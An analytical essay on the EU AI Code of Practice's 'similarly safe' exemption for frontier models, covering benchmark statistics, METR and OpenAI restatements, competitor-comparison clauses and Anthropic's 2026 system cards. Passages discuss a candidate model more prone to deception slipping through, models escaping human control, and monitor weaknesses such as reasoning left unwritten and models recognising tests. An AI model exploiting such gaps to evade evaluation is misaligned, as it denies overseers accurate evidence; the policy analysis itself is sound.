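Benchmark scores vary by chance, so the benchmark condition needs a rule for uncertainty, and the Code's wording supports at least three. "Lower than or equal to" could apply directly to the measured scores. "Within a negligible margin of error" could allow a measured increase small enough to be due to chance. Under a further sentence, developers should allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that uncertainty should count against the candidate.

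The word "margin" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A wide non-inferiority margin is lenient because it tolerates a larger increase in risk, whereas a wide safety margin is strict because it keeps the candidate further from the limit.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 independent questions, the reference model's true accuracy is 60%, and a higher score means more danger. The standard error of the difference between two models is then about 3.1 points. The table shows how often a candidate would pass under each reading, assuming four such benchmarks that are independent of each other and ignoring exact ties. In the last column, the candidate's true accuracy is 3 points higher than the reference's on one benchmark and so low on the others that it is sure to pass them.

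| Reading | Same as the reference, one benchmark | Same as the reference, four benchmarks | 3 points higher on one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured score must be no higher | 50% | 6% | 16% |
| An increase within 1.96 standard errors is excused | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| The upper 95% bound must be below a 3-point margin | 25% | 0.4% | 5% |

Excusing an increase because it could be due to chance repeats the old mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. It also makes it easier for a more capable model to pass when the benchmark is small. With 100 questions instead of 500, the candidate that is 3 points more capable would pass 94% of the time.

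The upper-bound reading fits the text best. Minor increases without material risk define the tolerated margin, and the allowance for measurement error sets how far below that margin the estimate must stay. On the lenient reading, a less precise measurement would make it easier to qualify, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to widen the safety margin when uncertainty is greater. The word "negligible" is also evidence against the lenient reading, since a 6-point margin of error on a benchmark is hardly negligible. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 18,400 questions per model.

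But the upper-bound reading also has a practical problem, because it requires large benchmarks. With a 3-point margin, each of the four benchmarks would need about 5,600 questions for an identical model to pass all of them 80% of the time. Most people would not consider a test of that size light-weight. Pairing the models' answers to the same questions would reduce the number, perhaps by half or more, and developers with several good benchmarks might then have enough questions. Developers with only small benchmarks would have to do the full assessment on many models that are no riskier.

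Appendix 2, which contains the rule, sets no error rate, minimum power or numerical margin. The European Commission's text requires rigorous evaluations, and its glossary lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power among the ways to demonstrate rigour. A developer who ignored power would therefore struggle to claim to have followed the Code, but developers who planned for 50% power and for 90% power could both make that claim. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could set these numbers without rewriting the rule.

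The interpretation matters a great deal for the candidate from the worked example. Suppose it also matches the reference on general capabilities and raises no new scenarios. It passed the non-inferiority tests in biology, cyber and autonomy, so it meets the benchmark condition even on the strictest of these readings that allows a margin. Deception is a propensity, and its measured rise was not statistically significant, so a developer could conclude that it knows of no difference and claim the status for loss of control.

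This would probably misuse the rule. The requirement for a sufficiently wide safety margin applies to known differences as well as to benchmarks, and it covers uncertainty such as an upper bound of 3.2 points. Still, the candidate fails the intersection-union test only on the one endpoint for which the Code requires no benchmark.

### What a developer gains from the status

A developer that establishes the status for one risk gets two exemptions for that risk. It doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators before release. After release, it doesn't have to give external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards.

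Developers normally have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Another exemption lets them skip this if the model is similarly safe or safer "for each identified systemic risk". This is an intersection-union rule across domains, in addition to the one across benchmarks, so the developer must still report if the model fails the condition for even one risk.

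The Code also exempts developers from any requirement to publish a summary of their report on a similarly safe model. If all of a developer's models are similarly safe, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. The Code doesn't specify whether a model must qualify for every risk to get this exemption, but requiring this seems more sensible because a public summary covers the whole model.

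Granting exemptions one risk at a time makes good use of the few qualified external evaluators, who can do more good by examining a risk that may have increased than by retesting one that hasn't. In the worked example, a cautious developer could claim the status for biology and cyber and let outsiders concentrate on loss of control. However, as with any set of separate claims, the chance of at least one mistaken exemption grows with the number of risks. Capping that overall chance at 5% would require a correction, whereas the six-monthly exemption needs none.

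A mistaken exemption is also hard to discover. The developer itself decides that the model qualifies, and the exemption then removes the outsiders most likely to find the mistake. The main remaining check is the AI Office, which receives the developer's unredacted report. The report must justify the choice of reference, explain how the candidate met each condition, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The public may never learn that a developer relied on the rule, because the same status removes the duty to publish a summary.

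If the reference later loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows that it was dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time in this industry, but another part of the Code partly remedies this. It gives a serious incident involving a "similar model", which by definition includes the reference, as an example of grounds for updating the candidate's report, and the developer must make that update within a reasonable time.

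### How METR and OpenAI restate the rule

Small changes in wording can turn "every" into "some", and so turn an intersection-union test into a much weaker one. METR's template is a useful check because it turns the Code into promises that a company could copy. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and warns that it doesn't represent METR's recommendations or necessarily reduce risks to acceptable levels.

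The template reproduces the three conditions closely, including the "negligible margin of error". It requires the candidate to score at or below the reference on relevant benchmarks, but omits the word "all". A reader would probably still take this to mean each benchmark, though a company with one bad result might argue that only the average has to meet this condition. The template also applies the general safety margins that a developer uses when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but gives no number for them.

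METR tightened one passage between August and November 2025. The August version listed "conduct lighter-touch evaluations" as a simplification available to a company with a similarly safe model. The November version instead lists these evaluations as work the company will still do. It keeps full assessments for any risk where the model doesn't qualify, and adds that the model returns to the full framework if the determination fails for any reason other than a change in the reference. It also lets the company reduce publication "for the specific risks where similarity is established", which interprets the ambiguous exemption as applying risk by risk.

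OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the circumstances in which the company will not consider a six-monthly report update necessary. One is that the model "is considered similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The framework omits the Code's phrase "for each identified systemic risk". Taken literally, the shorter wording could let OpenAI skip the update for all risks when a model qualified as similarly safe or safer only on cyber risk.

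OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since the document is a public summary and signatories have agreed to follow the Code's own wording. But the summary is also looser about when a developer can skip the update. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed, while OpenAI's version mentions only material changes in capabilities. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would seem to be exempt. The policy describes what OpenAI may do, and doesn't show that it has used the status for any particular model.

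Harmful manipulation would make the full claim difficult for OpenAI. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model at scale, but the Code requires benchmark comparisons for each risk. A developer without a suitable manipulation benchmark can't establish the status for that risk, and therefore can't for all of them.

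Most of OpenAI's framework assigns models to absolute tiers rather than comparing them with each other. It defines three levels of capability for cyber, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and OpenAI decides which level a model has reached. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Like a non-inferiority test, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so it has no stated error rate. A new model can also be considerably riskier than its predecessor while staying in the same tier, and a direct comparison would reveal the increase.

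### Comparing with competitors instead

Some developers also have clauses that compare their models with those of other companies. These comparisons concern whether weaker safeguards on a candidate model would add much to an existing danger, rather than whether the candidate is riskier than a model someone has already accepted.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly.

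| Developer | Version | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust the safeguards for the capability in question, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
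| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic argued in that version that its contribution to the total risk would be small in such a situation. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government for regulation. OpenAI's clause is narrower. It requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model, assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and make a public acknowledgement. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

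OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, presents the clause as a response to shifts in the industry. The *Preparedness Framework* itself puts the clause in a separate section headed "Marginal risk". When OpenAI published the governance framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

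The case for these clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards on a similar one may burden its developer heavily without protecting anyone. This argument is stronger in some risk domains than in others, which is a good reason to limit any adjustment to the domain concerned.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same. Bad actors must know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because models can have complementary strengths. Someone planning an attack may also use the best-known model. If so, weakening that model's safeguards makes the attack easier, even though a more dangerous model exists.

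The risk of accidents depends on how many people use a model. If two companies release models that give harmful health advice, more people are exposed than if only one does. With loss of control, the risks may add up almost completely. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

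The statistical difficulty is at least as serious, because a company can run its own earlier model as often as it likes but may not know a competitor's safeguards. To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, the company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If any of these is false, the adjustment is a mistake. This again has the form of an intersection-union test, which requires strong evidence for every part, but the frameworks don't explain how companies would establish each one. Competitive pressure also gives companies a reason to underestimate a rival's safeguards.

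The EU's Code allows one comparison with competitors. It exempts a model from the chapter's security requirements if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Guarding such a model against theft has little benefit, since a better one is available for free. But "capabilities" could mean overall ability or each dangerous ability separately. A model that was weaker than the open one on average but much better at cyberattacks would still be worth stealing. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that its model was inferior to one particular open model in every relevant domain. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU rules also allow such comparisons for safeguards against misuse.

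A baseline can stay fixed when competitors release new models. In its middle tier for chemical and biological risk, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A baseline with a fixed date can't drift the way one tied to a competitor's model can, but each year it becomes harder to find out what people could do with the old tools alone, especially once volunteers have learned from newer ones.

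### What Anthropic's system cards compare

Developers publish system cards, reports that describe a new model and its tests. Three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare the new model with others, but they use different reference models for different purposes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, assesses chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment (the danger that the model acts seriously against people's intentions). It concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model with the more capable Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, finds the model "not more capable overall" than Claude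 Fable 5.

| New model | Model it upgrades | Reference for capability | Conclusion on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | – | Anthropic's most capable model | – |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus- and Mythos-class models | Very low risk, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | No new concerning properties; Fable 5 had very low risk |

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the reference model. Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, so a claim that it was no more capable than Opus 4.8 would probably fail. Anthropic instead compares Opus 5 with Fable 5. This is reasonable for misuse, because Fable 5 was generally available and someone looking for help with an attack could already use it. It is less convincing for harms that depend on how many people use a model or how much independence they give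 it, because a cheaper or more popular model can cause more of these harms even if it is equally capable.

The Opus 5 comparison is qualified by general availability, which matters because a weaker model that anyone can use may still add to the risk if the company's most capable model is available only to selected customers. The conclusions for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refer to Anthropic's most capable model or classes of model without that qualification, so how much we can infer from them about added risk depends on who had access to those models at the time.

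"Overall" capability is also an aggregate. A model can be no more capable overall and still be better in cyber or biology, just as the candidate in the worked example was safer on average but more deceptive. A model can also have "no new concerning alignment properties" and still show an existing one more often. If Fable 5 sometimes deceived its users and Opus 5 did so twice as often, the property would not be new. Ruling out such an increase would require a separate comparison of rates.

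The Sonnet 5 card is the most informative of the three on this point because Anthropic states that a risk had risen, describing Sonnet 5 as having "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". "Very low" is an absolute rating, and "higher" gives only the direction of the change. A non-inferiority test would also need the size of the increase. It could be small enough to fall within a sensible margin, or it could be large and still leave the risk very low if the earlier risk was almost zero.

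Publishing both the rating and the comparison is better practice than publishing the rating alone, because the comparison can reveal a gradual drift while the rating stays at "very low". If the rating changes, readers also need to know whether its definition has stayed the same.

The measurements behind such ratings can also be flawed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and candid about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. It raises three concerns: monitoring the model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, the card underestimates how well the model recognises when it is being tested, and the graders come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay states that none of this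 shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

These faults would distort a comparison less than an absolute rating if they affected both models equally, but there is little reason to expect that. A newer model may write down less of its reasoning or resemble its graders more closely, and either could make it look safer than its predecessor when it isn't.

None of the three verdicts, as worded, meets the full test. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the conclusion about capability covers the model as a whole, but the test requires a separate result in each domain against a margin set in advance. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic would have to show that the upper bound on the increase in alignment risk over the earlier Sonnet was below such a margin, and do the same for every other domain. That is a demanding standard, and Anthropic's stated aim in these assessments is to judge risk under its own scaling policy, not to prove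 that each model is no riskier than the last.
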